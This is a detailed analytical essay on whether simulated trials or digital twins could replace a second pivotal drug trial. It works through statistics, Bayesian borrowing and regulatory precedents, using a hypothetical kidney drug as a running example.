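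More patients also help to show whether a drug works in particular groups. If a fifth of tarvolide's patients are over 75, the margin of error for the effect in that group is about 4 units with one trial, which is larger than the effect itself, and about 3 with two, which is still not much use. A second trial is more helpful when the first had an unexpected result, such as a benefit only in women. Statisticians who examine 20 subgroups will often find a pattern like this by chance, and they can test it properly only in new patients.

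### Price, delay and patients on placebo

Published estimates of the cost of a Phase 3 trial vary widely. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* gives medians from $19 million to $200 million per trial, excluding the cost of capital and failed drugs. The cost depends heavily on the trial's size. *From Signal to Certainty* puts it at $5.9 million for trials with up to 100 patients and at up to $77.2 million for those with more than 1,000. It argues that a second trial could nearly double the overall cost of development, but that estimate seems too high, because the company pays for the laboratory work and earlier phases only once.

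The delay depends on when the second trial starts. Phase 3 trials take about 38 months, so a company that waits for the first result before starting the second could add more than three years. Most companies avoid this by running the two side by side, as the makers of aducanumab, baricitinib, itepekimab and sonelokimab did. The second trial then causes much less delay, although the two may compete for the same patients. But the company can't use the first trial's results to improve the second, such as by changing the creatinine test after a suspicious result. And if the drug fails, a second group of patients has already taken it needlessly.

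A second trial can also harm some patients. In a second tarvolide trial, 500 people would take placebo for three years. If the drug works, each of them would lose on average 3 units of kidney function that it could have preserved. Giving people placebo is easier to justify when both trials run at the same time and nobody yet knows whether the drug works. After a clear success in the first trial, doctors may be reluctant to enrol patients in a second one, and people outside the trial have to wait longer for the drug.

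One trial of 2,000 patients would avoid few of these burdens, since it needs as many patients as two trials of 1,000 and gives placebo to as many people. Running only one trial of 1,000 would avoid much more. But if the FDA holds that trial to the usual significance level, a useless drug is 40 times as likely to pass as under the two-trial rule. The confirmatory evidence then has to make up for the lost protection against chance and also reveal any fault in the trial itself.

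## Could a simulated trial supply the same evidence?

Van der Schaar and colleagues give five arguments that digital twins could make the replication of pivotal trials obsolete, in an appendix to their 2025 paper. The appendix is the strongest published case for replacing a second trial with a simulation. Each argument depends on a premise about what the simulation contains, and the appendix mostly assumes these premises without defending them.

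### Five arguments for digital twins

The first argument for simulated trials is that they could supply additional evidence that a result is reproducible. After a successful pivotal trial, a company would simulate the same trial on an independent population, with other ages, other illnesses and less regular tablet-taking, and see whether the results agreed. Agreement is only evidence if the simulation could have disagreed. A real second trial could, because chance effects in the first group of patients would not carry over to the second. Virtual patients can have new ages and illnesses, but if modellers base the patients' response to tarvolide on the first trial, the two results will nearly always agree.

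The authors also expect twins to show rare side effects that a single trial is too small to detect. But a simulation can show a harm only if the model already contains it, so even a million virtual patients will not reveal one that nobody suspects. If researchers already know that high concentrations of tarvolide damage the liver, a PBPK model can predict which patients will reach those concentrations, and a simulation can estimate how many there will be. The authors' example, a heart drug in patients who also have diabetes and high blood pressure, could be a similar case.

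Modellers could also use a twin to simulate the trial in other countries, health systems and groups of patients, which the authors think has the same value as a second trial. Modellers can do part of this well, because records of past patients show how fast kidney function declines in older people, or in places where fewer people take blood-pressure drugs. To predict tarvolide's benefit in these patients, they also need to know which characteristics change its effect. If the drug works only when the kidney disease comes from diabetes, as in the earlier example, but the modellers gave every virtual patient the same response, the simulated trial would wrongly show a benefit in patients without diabetes, in any country.

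The argument from efficiency and ethics is largely correct. A simulation takes much less time than a three-year trial, and nobody has to take a placebo. These are good reasons to prefer a simulation if it provides comparable evidence, but they don't show that it does. The example given for the argument is a synthetic control arm, which would replace the placebo patients in the first trial rather than replace the second trial. That would weaken the only real trial. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) gives the formula for the resulting bias, which is the average error in the model's predictions of how the treated patients would have done without the drug. If the model predicts a loss of 12 units but these patients would have lost only 10, because ordinary care has improved, a useless drug seems to preserve 2 units. Without real control patients, the trial's data cannot reveal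 this error.

The paper's final argument is that a twin can keep taking in new data, while a second trial's results are fixed. But almost everyone who takes tarvolide before approval is in one of its trials, so most of the new data would arrive after the decision. Being fixed is also an advantage in a confirmatory test. If modellers can revise a twin after seeing the first trial's result, they may keep correcting it until the two agree, even without intending to deceive. Yang describes a stricter procedure, in which modellers train the model on outside data, validate it and lock it before applying it to the current trial.

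Van der Schaar and colleagues write that full regulatory acceptance of twins will require "rigorous validation and stakeholder collaboration", and they do not claim that twins are ready for this role. They suggest running a twin alongside a live trial to compare its predictions with the outcomes, but the appendix cites no case in which anyone has done this for a second pivotal trial. The paper also cites a method that recreated a trial's results from observational data, but such data exist only for drugs already in ordinary use.

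### How a simulation repeats a lucky result

The main objection to a simulated second trial is that it can be circular. In an invented example, a company gives a useless drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200. By chance, the treated patients do better by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much patients vary. The standard error of this difference is √(2/200) = 0.1, so the effect is 2.0 standard errors from zero. This number, called *z*, is above 1.96, so the trial succeeds.

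The modellers now fit a simulator to the trial, so in the simulator the drug improves outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations. They run it with 2,000 virtual patients in each group. The standard error falls to √(2/2,000) = 0.032, and *z* rises to about 6.3. Chance would produce a result that strong in fewer than one in a billion real trials of a useless drug. But the simulation has added no information about the drug, because its 0.2 comes from the original trial, where it arose by luck. The modellers can choose any number of virtual patients, and with 20,000 in each group *z* would be 20.

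A smaller simulation has the same problem. With 200 virtual patients in each group, the simulated trial would succeed 52% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a real second trial of this drug.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that when a generative model learns only from a given dataset, its synthetic records cannot add new information about the wider population. If researchers analyse real and synthetic patients together as though all were real, they get false positives too often. They also cannot check whether the synthetic patients improved the estimate in a particular trial, because they do not know the drug's true effect.

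*Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (2025) reports experiments with trials that measure how long patients survive. Every generative method it covers produced too many false positives, even where the synthetic data scored well on resemblance to the real data. Filtering the generated data helped, but false positives still became more common as the researchers added more synthetic patients.

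Statisticians have valid ways to combine predictions with real data. One is prediction-powered inference, which measures the model's error on patients with known outcomes and uses it to correct the other predictions. According to Kulynych and colleagues, most such methods need real data for at least part of each record, and research on guarantees for fully synthetic data has only recently begun. A simulated second trial has no real outcomes for measuring the model's error.

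### What independent information would be worth

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a simulator doesn't have to learn from the first trial. Tarvolide's modellers could use laboratory measurements of how the drug acts on its target, the health records of people born with a gene variant that weakens the same target, and trials of related drugs. If a model built from these predicts a benefit, its agreement with the first trial adds some evidence that the drug works. Kulynych and colleagues likewise accept that synthetic data can help when the data draw on a relevant outside source. *In silico clinical trials in drug development* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers mostly calibrate or validate their models on clinical or preclinical results. It matters a great deal whether these results come from the trial that the simulation is supposed to confirm.

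The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a prediction supports the conclusion that the drug works. It is the probability of a result if the drug works, divided by the probability of the same result if it does not. A successful trial with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.025 = 36. If an independent simulator were right 80% of the time, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't, its prediction that a drug works would have a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The 80% is assumed for illustration.

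Suppose these ratios apply to 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. One trial passes 90 of the working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so a passing drug has an 80% chance of working. If the simulator then checks those drugs, it keeps 72 of the working ones and four or five of the useless ones, raising the chance to 94%. A second trial would instead keep 81 working drugs and probably no useless ones, raising the chance to 99.3%. About one in 17 of the drugs that passed the trial and the simulation would be useless, compared with one in 145 after two trials.

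A positive simulation is therefore some evidence that a drug works, but much weaker evidence than a positive trial. A single simulator would have to be right about 97% of the time to match a trial's ratio of 36. Three simulators with a ratio of 4 each would together exceed it, at 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but only if their mistakes were unrelated, which is unlikely if they draw on the same research. The chance that a drug works also depends on the share of drugs that work to begin with. If that share is 30%, the chance is 94% after one positive trial, 98% after a positive trial and a positive simulation, and 99.8% after two positive trials.

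A negative simulation would lower the estimated chance that the drug works from 80% to 50%. Regulators would need to see negative results as well as favourable ones, so the company would have to commit to the simulation before it knew the outcome.

A simulated trial could also count the same evidence twice. Tarvolide's mechanism and Phase 2 results may be why experts gave it a 10% chance. If so, a simulator built from that mechanism and those results would turn the same facts into a predicted trial result, and its true ratio would be close to 1. To add evidence, the simulator must use information the experts did not have, or draw a conclusion from their information that they could not.

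*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) tested whether existing simulators contain any information about the particular drug. It used 9,996 comparisons between treated and control groups, from 7,207 registered trials. Each model predicted the difference between the groups twice, once from the full description and once with everything that identified the treatment removed. For outcomes that patients either have or don't have, the error of a model trained on past trials was about a fifth lower than the error from always guessing the average effect. But the model did slightly better when the drug was hidden. Its accuracy came from patterns such as the kind of disease, the outcome and the type of control group.

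Claude Sonnet 5, a large language model, made some use of the drug's identity. Its error was 20% lower when the drug was shown than when it was hidden, while a perfect predictor could have achieved a reduction of about 82%. The 20% probably underestimates what the model had learned about drugs, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals what kind of drug it is. Smaller language models gained less from seeing the drug, so stronger ones may gain more. None of the models used individual patients' data or equations for the drug's action, and a good mechanistic simulator might do better. But the results show that a simulator can look fairly accurate while containing almost no information about the drug.

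Language models' predictions may also be circular in a less obvious way, because the models' training data may include the results of the trials they predict. Koyun could check this only for an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B. Specifying the drug reduced the model's error by 10% for trials whose results could have been in its training data, and by 1% for newer trials. The newer trials provided only 217 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

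### When the trial and the simulator share an error

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the trial's errors and the simulator's errors are independent. The simulator usually predicts success for 20% of useless drugs, but after a successful trial the relevant rate is the one among useless drugs that succeeded by chance, which can be far higher.

Suppose half the time the simulator repeats the trial's result, because it used the same data, and the other half it works as the independent simulator above. After a positive trial, it predicts success for 90% of the working drugs (50% + half of 80%) and 60% of the useless ones (50% + half of 20%). The ratio is now 1.5 instead of 4, so a positive simulation raises the chance that the drug works from 80% to 86%. If the simulator always repeats the trial, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 80%.

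The shared error may be systematic rather than random. In the earlier example, tarvolide distorts the laboratory's creatinine test. If the modellers estimated the drug's effect from Phase 2 patients whose samples went to the same laboratory, they would build this error into every virtual patient, even if they used no data from the pivotal trial.

A second real trial with the same creatinine test would share the error, and its ratio would be only about 1.7 instead of 36. But a company can send the new patients' blood samples to another laboratory to check whether the effect was real. Modellers can change an assumption about the test, but they need new measurements to find out which assumption is right.

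### Borrowing from a model

Statisticians could use the simulation's prediction to set the prior distribution in a Bayesian analysis of the first trial, as well as using it as a test that a drug passes or fails. The prior gives a probability to each possible size of effect, based on what they knew before the trial. They combine it with the trial's data to get a posterior distribution, which describes what they know afterwards.

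In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on such analyses. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) allows companies to define success as

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

where *d* is the drug's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is the required probability. It covers the use of evidence from earlier trials, from outside control patients, and from adults when the new trial is in children. Statisticians call this borrowing.

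Statisticians usually discount the old data they borrow. One method, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the old data have no influence, and at 1 an old patient counts as much as a new one. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) uses the example of a pilot study of 100 patients. A power of 0.3 would borrow the equivalent of 30 patients, which is called the effective sample size. Statisticians can fix the power in advance or estimate it from how well the old and new data agree, as in the methods covered by *From priors to performance* (2026).

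A simulation's effective sample size does not depend on how many virtual patients the computer generated. Suppose the simulation predicts that tarvolide preserves 3 units, and the statisticians decide to give this prediction the weight of 200 real patients. The 1,000-patient trial then finds a benefit of only 1.5 units. The trial result alone gives about a 95% probability that the drug has some benefit, which is less than the 97.5% the company needs. Including the simulation raises the estimate to (1,000 × 1.5 + 200 × 3) / 1,200 = 1.75 units and the probability to 98%, so the trial succeeds.

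The simulation would also raise a useless drug's chance of passing from 2.5% to 6.7%. If the statisticians counted the simulation as 1,000 patients, that chance would be 68%. If they counted it as more than about 366, the simulation would meet the success criterion before the trial had enrolled anyone. The FDA warns of the same danger when companies borrow adult data for a trial in children. Unless the adult results are discounted, they would already meet the usual criteria and would often overwhelm the results of the children's trial.

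A model's estimate of its own uncertainty is not a safe guide to how much weight to give its predictions. In Koyun's test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave ranges that should have contained the real result 90% of the time, but only 70% did. If its errors followed a bell curve, a prior based on those ranges would have about two and a half times the weight it should.

A lower standard of proof can also look like extra information. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) therefore compares each borrowing method with an ordinary test that has the same false-positive rate. By that comparison, the 200-patient prior for tarvolide offers no advantage. With the prior, the drug passes whenever the trial shows a benefit of more than 1.39 units, which is the same threshold as an ordinary test at a significance level of 6.7%.

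Many Bayesian statisticians would reply that this is the wrong comparison. The false-positive rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug doesn't work, whereas a regulator wants to know the probability that it does, given all the evidence. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that tying Bayesian decisions to error rates causes confusion. If independent evidence favours tarvolide, a regulator can reasonably require less evidence from the trial. This reply is sound as long as the prior is accurate.

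The FDA accepts part of it. If the agency and the company agree, a trial that borrows outside evidence need not keep its false-positive rate to 2.5%. The company must then specify the prior in advance, include unfavourable evidence, examine what would happen if the prior were wrong, including if the drug had no effect, and consider whether it could manage without borrowing. Most proposals so far have been for children and rare diseases, where patients are hard to find. Tarvolide's maker would find borrowing harder to justify, because the drug treats a common disease and there are enough patients for a second trial.

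The precedents in the draft guidance all use data from real patients. For Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection approved in 2022, the main analysis of the Phase 3 trial borrowed data from a Phase 2 trial. Models played a larger part for the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin. The company predicted children's responses from earlier studies and the children's own starting measurements, and used the predictions in supportive analyses of trials in children. This is close to what a digital twin does, but the children still took the drugs, so their results could show that the model was wrong.

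### How many useless drugs would it take to test a simulator?

Random assignment and the choice of significance level set a randomised trial's false-positive rate at 2.5%, even for a drug unlike any before, as long as the trial has no other faults. Nothing in a simulator's design provides a similar guarantee, so someone has to measure how often the simulator is wrong, using drugs whose real effects are already known.

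Suppose a simulator has a false positive rate of 2.5%, meaning that it predicts success for 2.5% of ineffective drugs. The probability that it produces no false positives on *n* ineffective drugs is 0.975ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 119. Showing with 95% confidence that a simulator's rate is below 2.5% therefore requires testing it on about 119 ineffective drugs if it produces no false positives, or 188 if it produces one. Even a simulator with an actual rate of 1% would have only a 30% chance of getting all 119 right.

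Modellers could show more modestly that the false-alarm rate is below 20% by testing the simulator on only 14 ineffective drugs, provided it raised no false alarms. They would also have to test it on drugs that work, because a simulator that always predicted failure would never raise a false alarm.

These numbers hold only if the drugs are representative of those the simulator will be used to assess, and if the modellers did not use the drugs' results to build it. Ten failed drugs with the same target would not count as ten separate tests. There probably aren't 119 suitable failed drugs for kidney disease alone, so tarvolide's modellers would have to include other diseases and argue that a simulator accurate for those is also accurate for kidney disease.

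A simulator that learns from the first trial is much harder to test. It has to be tested on useless drugs that passed their first trial by luck, and only one useless drug in 40 passes that way. Finding 119 of them would take about 4,760 useless drugs. If modellers keep the first trial's data out of the simulator, they can test it on ordinary failures instead, but they still have to look for errors that the simulator and the first trial might share.

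## Which human trials have models already replaced?

Regulators have accepted models in place of several kinds of human trial. In most cases, a company had already shown in ordinary trials that its drug worked and wanted to change its use, for instance by giving it less often or to younger patients. Modellers predicted the drug's exposure (how much of it is in the body over time), and the company argued that similar exposure would bring similar benefits and harms.

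### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda, is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours by blocking PD-1, a protein on immune cells. Patients initially received 2 mg per kilogram of body weight by infusion every three weeks. Merck later switched to a flat 200 mg every three weeks, after an analysis showed the two doses gave similar exposure. It then proposed 400 mg every six weeks, which would halve hospital visits.

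Patients would get the same total amount of drug on the new schedule, but their levels would rise and fall more. Suppose the body removes half the drug every three weeks. On 200 mg every three weeks, the amount in the body eventually ranges from 400 mg just after an infusion to 200 mg just before the next. On 400 mg every six weeks, it ranges from about 533 mg to 133 mg. The average is the same, but the peak is a third higher, which might cause more side effects. The trough (the lowest level) is also a third lower, which might let the tumour grow.

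The direct test would be to randomise patients between the two schedules. If about 40% of patients respond to the drug, a trial with 90% power would need about 1,000 patients to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points in the response rate. Merck might have needed several such trials, because the FDA had by then approved pembrolizumab for 13 forms of cancer, according to AACR's *Revising the Dosing of a Cancer Immunotherapeutic* (2020).

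Merck used a model instead of a trial to assess a new pembrolizumab schedule, 400 mg every six weeks. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma* that the modellers simulated drug levels on this schedule using data from 2,993 patients with melanoma or lung cancer in five trials. Simulated exposure was similar to that on the approved schedules and lower than on the highest dose tested, 10 mg per kilogram every two weeks. Earlier trials had also found similar benefits and side effects over at least a fivefold range of doses, which suggests that a somewhat lower trough (the drug level just before the next dose) should make little difference.

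The European Commission accepted this argument in March 2019 for the cancers treated with pembrolizumab alone, but the FDA did not. On 18 February 2020, Merck (2020) announced that it had received a complete response letter, which the FDA sends when it refuses an application, but did not give the agency's reasons.

Two things changed over the next ten weeks. The pandemic made every hospital visit a risk for people with cancer, and Merck cited it when it resubmitted the applications. Results also arrived from patients who had received the new schedule. In one group of Merck's KEYNOTE-555 trial, which began in 2019, 101 people with advanced melanoma all received 400 mg every six weeks. On 27 April, Merck (2020) reported that tumours had shrunk enough to count as a response in 17 of the first 44 patients, or 39%. The FDA approved the schedule for all adult uses the next day, more than five months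 before its deadline.

Accounts differ on how much these 44 patients mattered. The AACR, the cancer research association at whose meeting the results were presented, described the approval as based on them. In its notice, the FDA (2020) based the decision on the modelling and the exposure–response analyses, and listed the patients' results among the supporting evidence. Those results could not have been enough by themselves, because the trial had no comparison group and the margin of error for the response rate ran from 24% to 55%, so the new schedule could have been considerably worse than the old one. But they ruled out a complete failure, and the trial also provided the first measured drug levels on the six-week schedule. These data probably made a difference, since the FDA had refused the modelling without them and accepted it with them, though the pandemic may have mattered as much.

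The FDA also gave only accelerated approval and warned that it might require a further trial to prove the schedule's benefit. The schedule was still on the US label in 2026, according to NDCList's *FDA Label for Keytruda*.

Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work for Merck, later found that measured drug levels stayed within the range the model had predicted. The response rate was 50.5% among all 101 patients, up from 39% among the first 44. It may have risen partly because some patients took up to nine months to respond, but the change also shows how little anyone could conclude from the first 44.

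The FDA's *Pharmacokinetic-Based Criteria for Supporting Alternative Dosing Regimens of Programmed Cell Death Receptor-1* (2022) sets out general criteria for changing the dosing schedule of antibodies that block PD-1 or its partner PD-L1. A company can rely on modelling if the average and trough drug levels on the new schedule are no more than 20% lower than on the schedule originally used to prove the drug's effect. The peak should be no more than 25% higher, unless clinical evidence shows that a higher peak is safe. A company whose schedule misses these limits may need a clinical study.

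Whether a new schedule meets the criteria can depend on which schedule it is compared with. In KEYNOTE-555, the steady-state trough was 22% lower than the model's figure for 200 mg every three weeks, which would narrowly miss the limit. It was 4% higher than the model's figure for the original dose of 2 mg per kilogram, which the guidance would use as the reference. The criteria also apply only to this group of antibodies, for which the FDA had years of experience and many trials, so Tarvolide's maker could not use them to justify a weekly tablet.

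### Schedules that no efficacy trial had tested

The change was easier for nivolumab, another antibody against PD-1. Its maker, Bristol Myers Squibb, wanted to replace infusions every two weeks with 480 mg every four weeks. Modellers used data from 3,817 patients and predicted the same average drug level as on the original dose, with a trough 16% lower and a peak 45% higher, according to *Extended-Interval Dosing Strategy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Lung Cancer*. The predicted peak was still lower than on 10 mg per kilogram every two weeks, a dose that patients in early trials had tolerated well. Another simulation predicted similar response rates and survival on the two schedules in three cancers.

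The FDA approved the schedule in 2018. *Scoping review of the role of pharmacometrics in model-informed drug development* describes the evidence as modelling and safety data "without direct clinical efficacy data". Two years later, the agency found almost the same kind of evidence insufficient for pembrolizumab. The FDA has not explained the difference, but it may be because a six-week gap between doses is a bigger step than a four-week gap.

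Observed results played a larger part for cetuximab, an older antibody against bowel cancer and head and neck cancers. In 2021 the FDA allowed doctors to give it every two weeks instead of every week. A model predicted similar exposure to the drug on both schedules. Because many hospitals were already using the two-week schedule, the company could add response and survival results from published studies, and survival data from the records of ordinary patients on each schedule.

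Models can also predict the effect of an untested dose that lies between two tested ones. The main trial of valbenazine, a drug for involuntary movements, tested 40 mg and 80 mg, and in 2021 the FDA approved 60 mg as well. This kind of interpolation is about the safest prediction a model can make, because the effects of the doses on either side are known.

### From adults to children with epilepsy

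Partial-onset seizures begin in one part of the brain. For decades, a company that had shown its drug prevented these seizures in adults had to run new trials in children, adding either the drug or a placebo to their usual treatment. Companies struggled to recruit for these trials because few parents want to risk months of placebo for a child with frequent seizures when doctors can already prescribe similar drugs. The FDA no longer requires these trials for children aged two and over. Under its 2019 guidance, it accepts the adult trials as proof that the drug works in children if the company finds a dose that gives children the same exposure as adults and studies the drug's safety in children.

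To find the dose, the company first measures drug levels in a fairly small number of children of different ages. Modellers fit a pharmacokinetic model to the measurements, often starting from the rule of thumb that drug clearance rises with body weight to the power 0.75. By that rule, a 20 kg child clears a drug 39% as fast as a 70 kg adult, because (20/70)^0.75 = 0.39. If the adult dose is 200 mg, the child needs about 78 mg. Scaling directly by weight would give only 57 mg, which might be too little. The modellers then simulate many children and adjust the dose until the range of exposures matches that of adults for whom the drug worked.

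The model cannot show that the same exposure has the same effect in a child's brain as in an adult's. Regulators needed trial evidence for that assumption to justify the extrapolation, and they had a lot of it because they had previously required separate trials in children. In 2012 Pellock and colleagues compared placebo-controlled trials of five epilepsy drugs in adults and children, and found that the effects in adults predicted those in children aged two and over well. The FDA analysed trial data from drugs tested in both groups and concluded that the relationship between exposure and seizure reduction was also similar.

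In 2017 the FDA approved eslicarbazepine and lacosamide for children aged four and over on this basis. Children still took part in research, with more than 300 providing safety data for each drug, but the new approach spared them from receiving placebo. The agency has since approved some epilepsy drugs for patients as young as one month. The assumption is less secure in babies, whose brains are still developing quickly. A placebo-controlled trial of topiramate in infants found no significant benefit, although the drug works in older patients.

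A trial of eslicarbazepine in children conflicted with the extrapolation from adults. Kirkham and colleagues (2020) found no significant benefit overall in a placebo-controlled trial of about 300 children aged 2 to 18, though the results looked better in children over six. The EMA approved the drug only for children above that age, while the FDA approved it from age four. The trial may have missed a real effect, perhaps because the youngest children received too little of the drug. Or the drug may work less well in the youngest children, in which case the extrapolation is wrong for them. Matching their exposure to that of adults cannot settle the question, because it assumes that the same exposure works equally well in both groups.

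### Drug interactions

Many patients take several drugs, and one drug can change the level of another. Companies normally test this in a short study, often with one or two dozen healthy volunteers. The volunteers take the new drug alone, then together with a drug that blocks or stimulates the enzyme that breaks the new drug down. There are too many combinations to test them all, so modellers add these enzymes to PBPK models and predict some of the results.

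The leukaemia and lymphoma drug ibrutinib is a well-known example. An enzyme called CYP3A breaks it down so fast that most of a dose never reaches the bloodstream. Volunteers who also took ketoconazole, which strongly blocks the enzyme, had 24 times the usual exposure. Others took rifampicin, which stimulates the enzyme, and their exposure fell to about a tenth. The company then used its model to predict the effects of weaker drugs it had not tested. The model predicted that two moderate blockers, erythromycin and diltiazem, would raise exposure six- to ninefold in people who took ibrutinib on an empty stomach. The FDA included these predictions in the drug's first label in 2013, with an instruction to cut the daily dose to 140 mg for patients taking a moderate blocker.

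When researchers later tested erythromycin in patients, exposure to the cancer drug rose only about threefold. Part of the gap may be because the simulation assumed an empty stomach. The label's dose for leukaemia and lymphoma patients on a moderate blocker is now 280 mg, twice the original dose. The model correctly predicted a large interaction, and its overestimate favoured a lower dose with less risk of side effects, but doctors may have given some patients less of the drug than they needed as a result.

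The studies that the model replaced would have measured blood levels of ibrutinib for a few days, mostly in people without cancer, so this use of models has little to do with whether the drug works against the disease.

### The diclofenac gel

Models have come closest to replacing a late-stage trial in the case of a generic diclofenac gel. A company that copies an approved drug doesn't have to prove again that the drug works, only that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same amount of drug at the same rate. For a tablet, measuring the drug in volunteers' blood is usually enough to show this. This is harder for diclofenac gel, because people rub it on the skin over a painful joint and the drug acts in the joint. Two gels could produce the same low level in the blood but different levels in the joint. The FDA therefore recommended a study in people with knee arthritis, comparing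 pain relief from the copy, the original and a placebo.

In 2019 the FDA approved a generic diclofenac gel without that study. Three of the agency's scientists, Tsakalozou, Babiskin and Zhao, described the decision in 2021. A PBPK model computed how the drug moves from the gel through the skin and into the blood and deeper tissues. After checking the model against measurements from real people, the modellers used it to compare the two gels in virtual people.

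The FDA also relied on evidence besides the model. The copy had the same ingredients as the original in essentially the same amounts, laboratory tests showed a similar structure and similar release of the drug, and a study in volunteers found equivalent blood levels. The model linked those blood levels to what happens in the joint. Even if it was wrong, two almost identical gels would probably work about equally well, and the original had already relieved pain in placebo-controlled trials. The trial that the model replaced was also a poor way to compare the gels, because pain scores vary so much between patients that a study of hundreds of people can miss a real difference.

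Such approvals have not become routine. The FDA started a pilot programme in 2023 to advise generic companies on this kind of evidence, according to *Model-Integrated Bioequivalence (MIBE) in Generic Drug Research*. FDA slides on the programme's first year list two completed meetings. One was about a long-acting injection that would otherwise need a study in many patients. The proposal still included a small human study to validate the model, and the meeting covered how often a simulated comparison would wrongly accept or reject a generic copy.

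### How often companies ask and the FDA agrees

Nearly every application for a new drug now includes some modelling. At a workshop on drug absorption models, Lanyan Fang of the FDA called model-informed drug development an integral part of all new drug applications, according to *Physiologically Based Biopharmaceutics Modelling*. But most of this modelling helps to choose doses or explain results, so its frequency is a poor guide to how often a model replaces a trial.

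The FDA's meeting programme for model-informed drug development began in 2018 as a pilot in which a company could discuss a proposed model with the agency at two meetings. Rajanikanth Madabushi, who led it for the FDA's drug center, counted 69 requests by the end of 2022. The FDA granted 51 of them, eight through written answers only, and denied 18. Fourteen of the denials came in the last two of those years, as companies sent in more requests. Granting a request means only that the FDA will discuss the model, which it can still reject.

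Madabushi lists four approvals that followed from these discussions, all for drugs already on the market: the two-week schedule for cetuximab, the 60 mg dose of valbenazine, a shorter infusion of the cancer drug ramucirumab, and a new way to start sotalol, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Sotalol can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, so patients begin it in hospital, and the new dosing strategy cut their stay from three days to one. The programme also covers the simulation of clinical trials, but Madabushi says the simulations are meant to help design real trials and select their patients.

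He also cites an industry survey in which companies reported savings of up to $70 million and said modelling had replaced some trials. The FDA has since made the programme permanent, though it remains small. The agency expects to grant one or two requests a quarter, and more if it has the staff, according to its *Model-Informed Drug Development Pilot Program* page. *Industry officials report mixed experiences with recent FDA pilot programs* (Eglovitch, 2024) quotes one industry representative who called the programme a "runaway success" but complained that the FDA had not applied its lessons to ordinary reviews.

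The FDA describes the role of models more modestly than the companies do. At a meeting with patient and consumer groups in December 2025, it said that modelling "serves to reduce uncertainty rather than replace traditional trial requirements" (FDA, 2025). Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with nivolumab, whose four-week schedule was approved without an efficacy trial, or with the children's epilepsy trials that companies no longer run. The statement does fit the requirement that matters for tarvolide, which is to show that a new drug works.

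### Has a model ever supplied the effect itself?

In all these cases, the drug had already benefited people in trials, and the model extended that effect to a new schedule, age group, drug combination or formulation. To do so, it mainly had to predict drug concentrations, which researchers can check within days or weeks in a small number of people, as they did for pembrolizumab in KEYNOTE-555. A simulated second trial of tarvolide would have to predict whether the drug protects the kidneys over three years. The only quick way to check that prediction would be to compare it with the first trial, whose own result is in doubt.

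Gabapentin for nerve pain after shingles is a partial exception. The FDA used a model as part of its evidence that the drug worked for this condition, but the model was built on trials in patients who had it.

The Animal Rule, a US regulation from 2002, is a harder case for this pattern. It allows the FDA to approve a drug without human evidence that it works, if the drug treats a life-threatening condition and trials in people would be unethical or impossible. One example is tecovirimat, a drug for smallpox. Smallpox no longer exists outside two laboratories, and nobody could infect volunteers with it. The makers gave the drug to monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus, and more of the treated animals survived. They then chose a human dose that produced higher drug levels in healthy people than those that had protected the monkeys. The FDA approved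 the drug in 2018, with safety data from 359 healthy volunteers.

No trial had ever shown a benefit in patients, so regulators can accept a model before a drug has been shown to work in people. But the evidence of benefit still came from controlled experiments, in which some animals got the drug and others got a placebo. As with the children's doses, the model predicted exposure, and relying on it meant assuming that the same exposure would bring the same benefit in people as in animals.

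Monkeypox virus also infects people, so researchers have since tested part of that assumption. In 2024 two placebo-controlled trials in patients with mpox, the disease the virus causes, found that tecovirimat did not make their sores heal faster. The drug might still work against smallpox, because the animals had a deadly infection and were treated early, while most of the patients had a milder illness and started treatment later. But the trials show that a drug can reach the right concentration in people without having the effect it had in the animals.

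Tarvolide's maker could not use the Animal Rule, because kidney disease is common and the company can run trials in people who have it.

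## Could a simulation count as confirmatory evidence in the United States?

Suppose tarvolide's pivotal trial succeeds and its maker wants to submit a simulated trial in place of a second real one. The company could present the simulation either as a second adequate and well-controlled investigation or as the confirmatory evidence that must accompany a single trial. The second option is much easier to justify under US law.

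### Can a trial without patients be a clinical investigation?

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed. The word "including" implies that some of these investigations can be nonclinical. The FDA already accepts adequate and well-controlled animal studies, so a company might claim the same status for a well-run simulation. But the FDA accepts those studies only under a special regulation, the Animal Rule, which does not cover simulations. The statute also uses the plural "clinical investigations", and a company with one trial and one simulation has only one clinical investigation.

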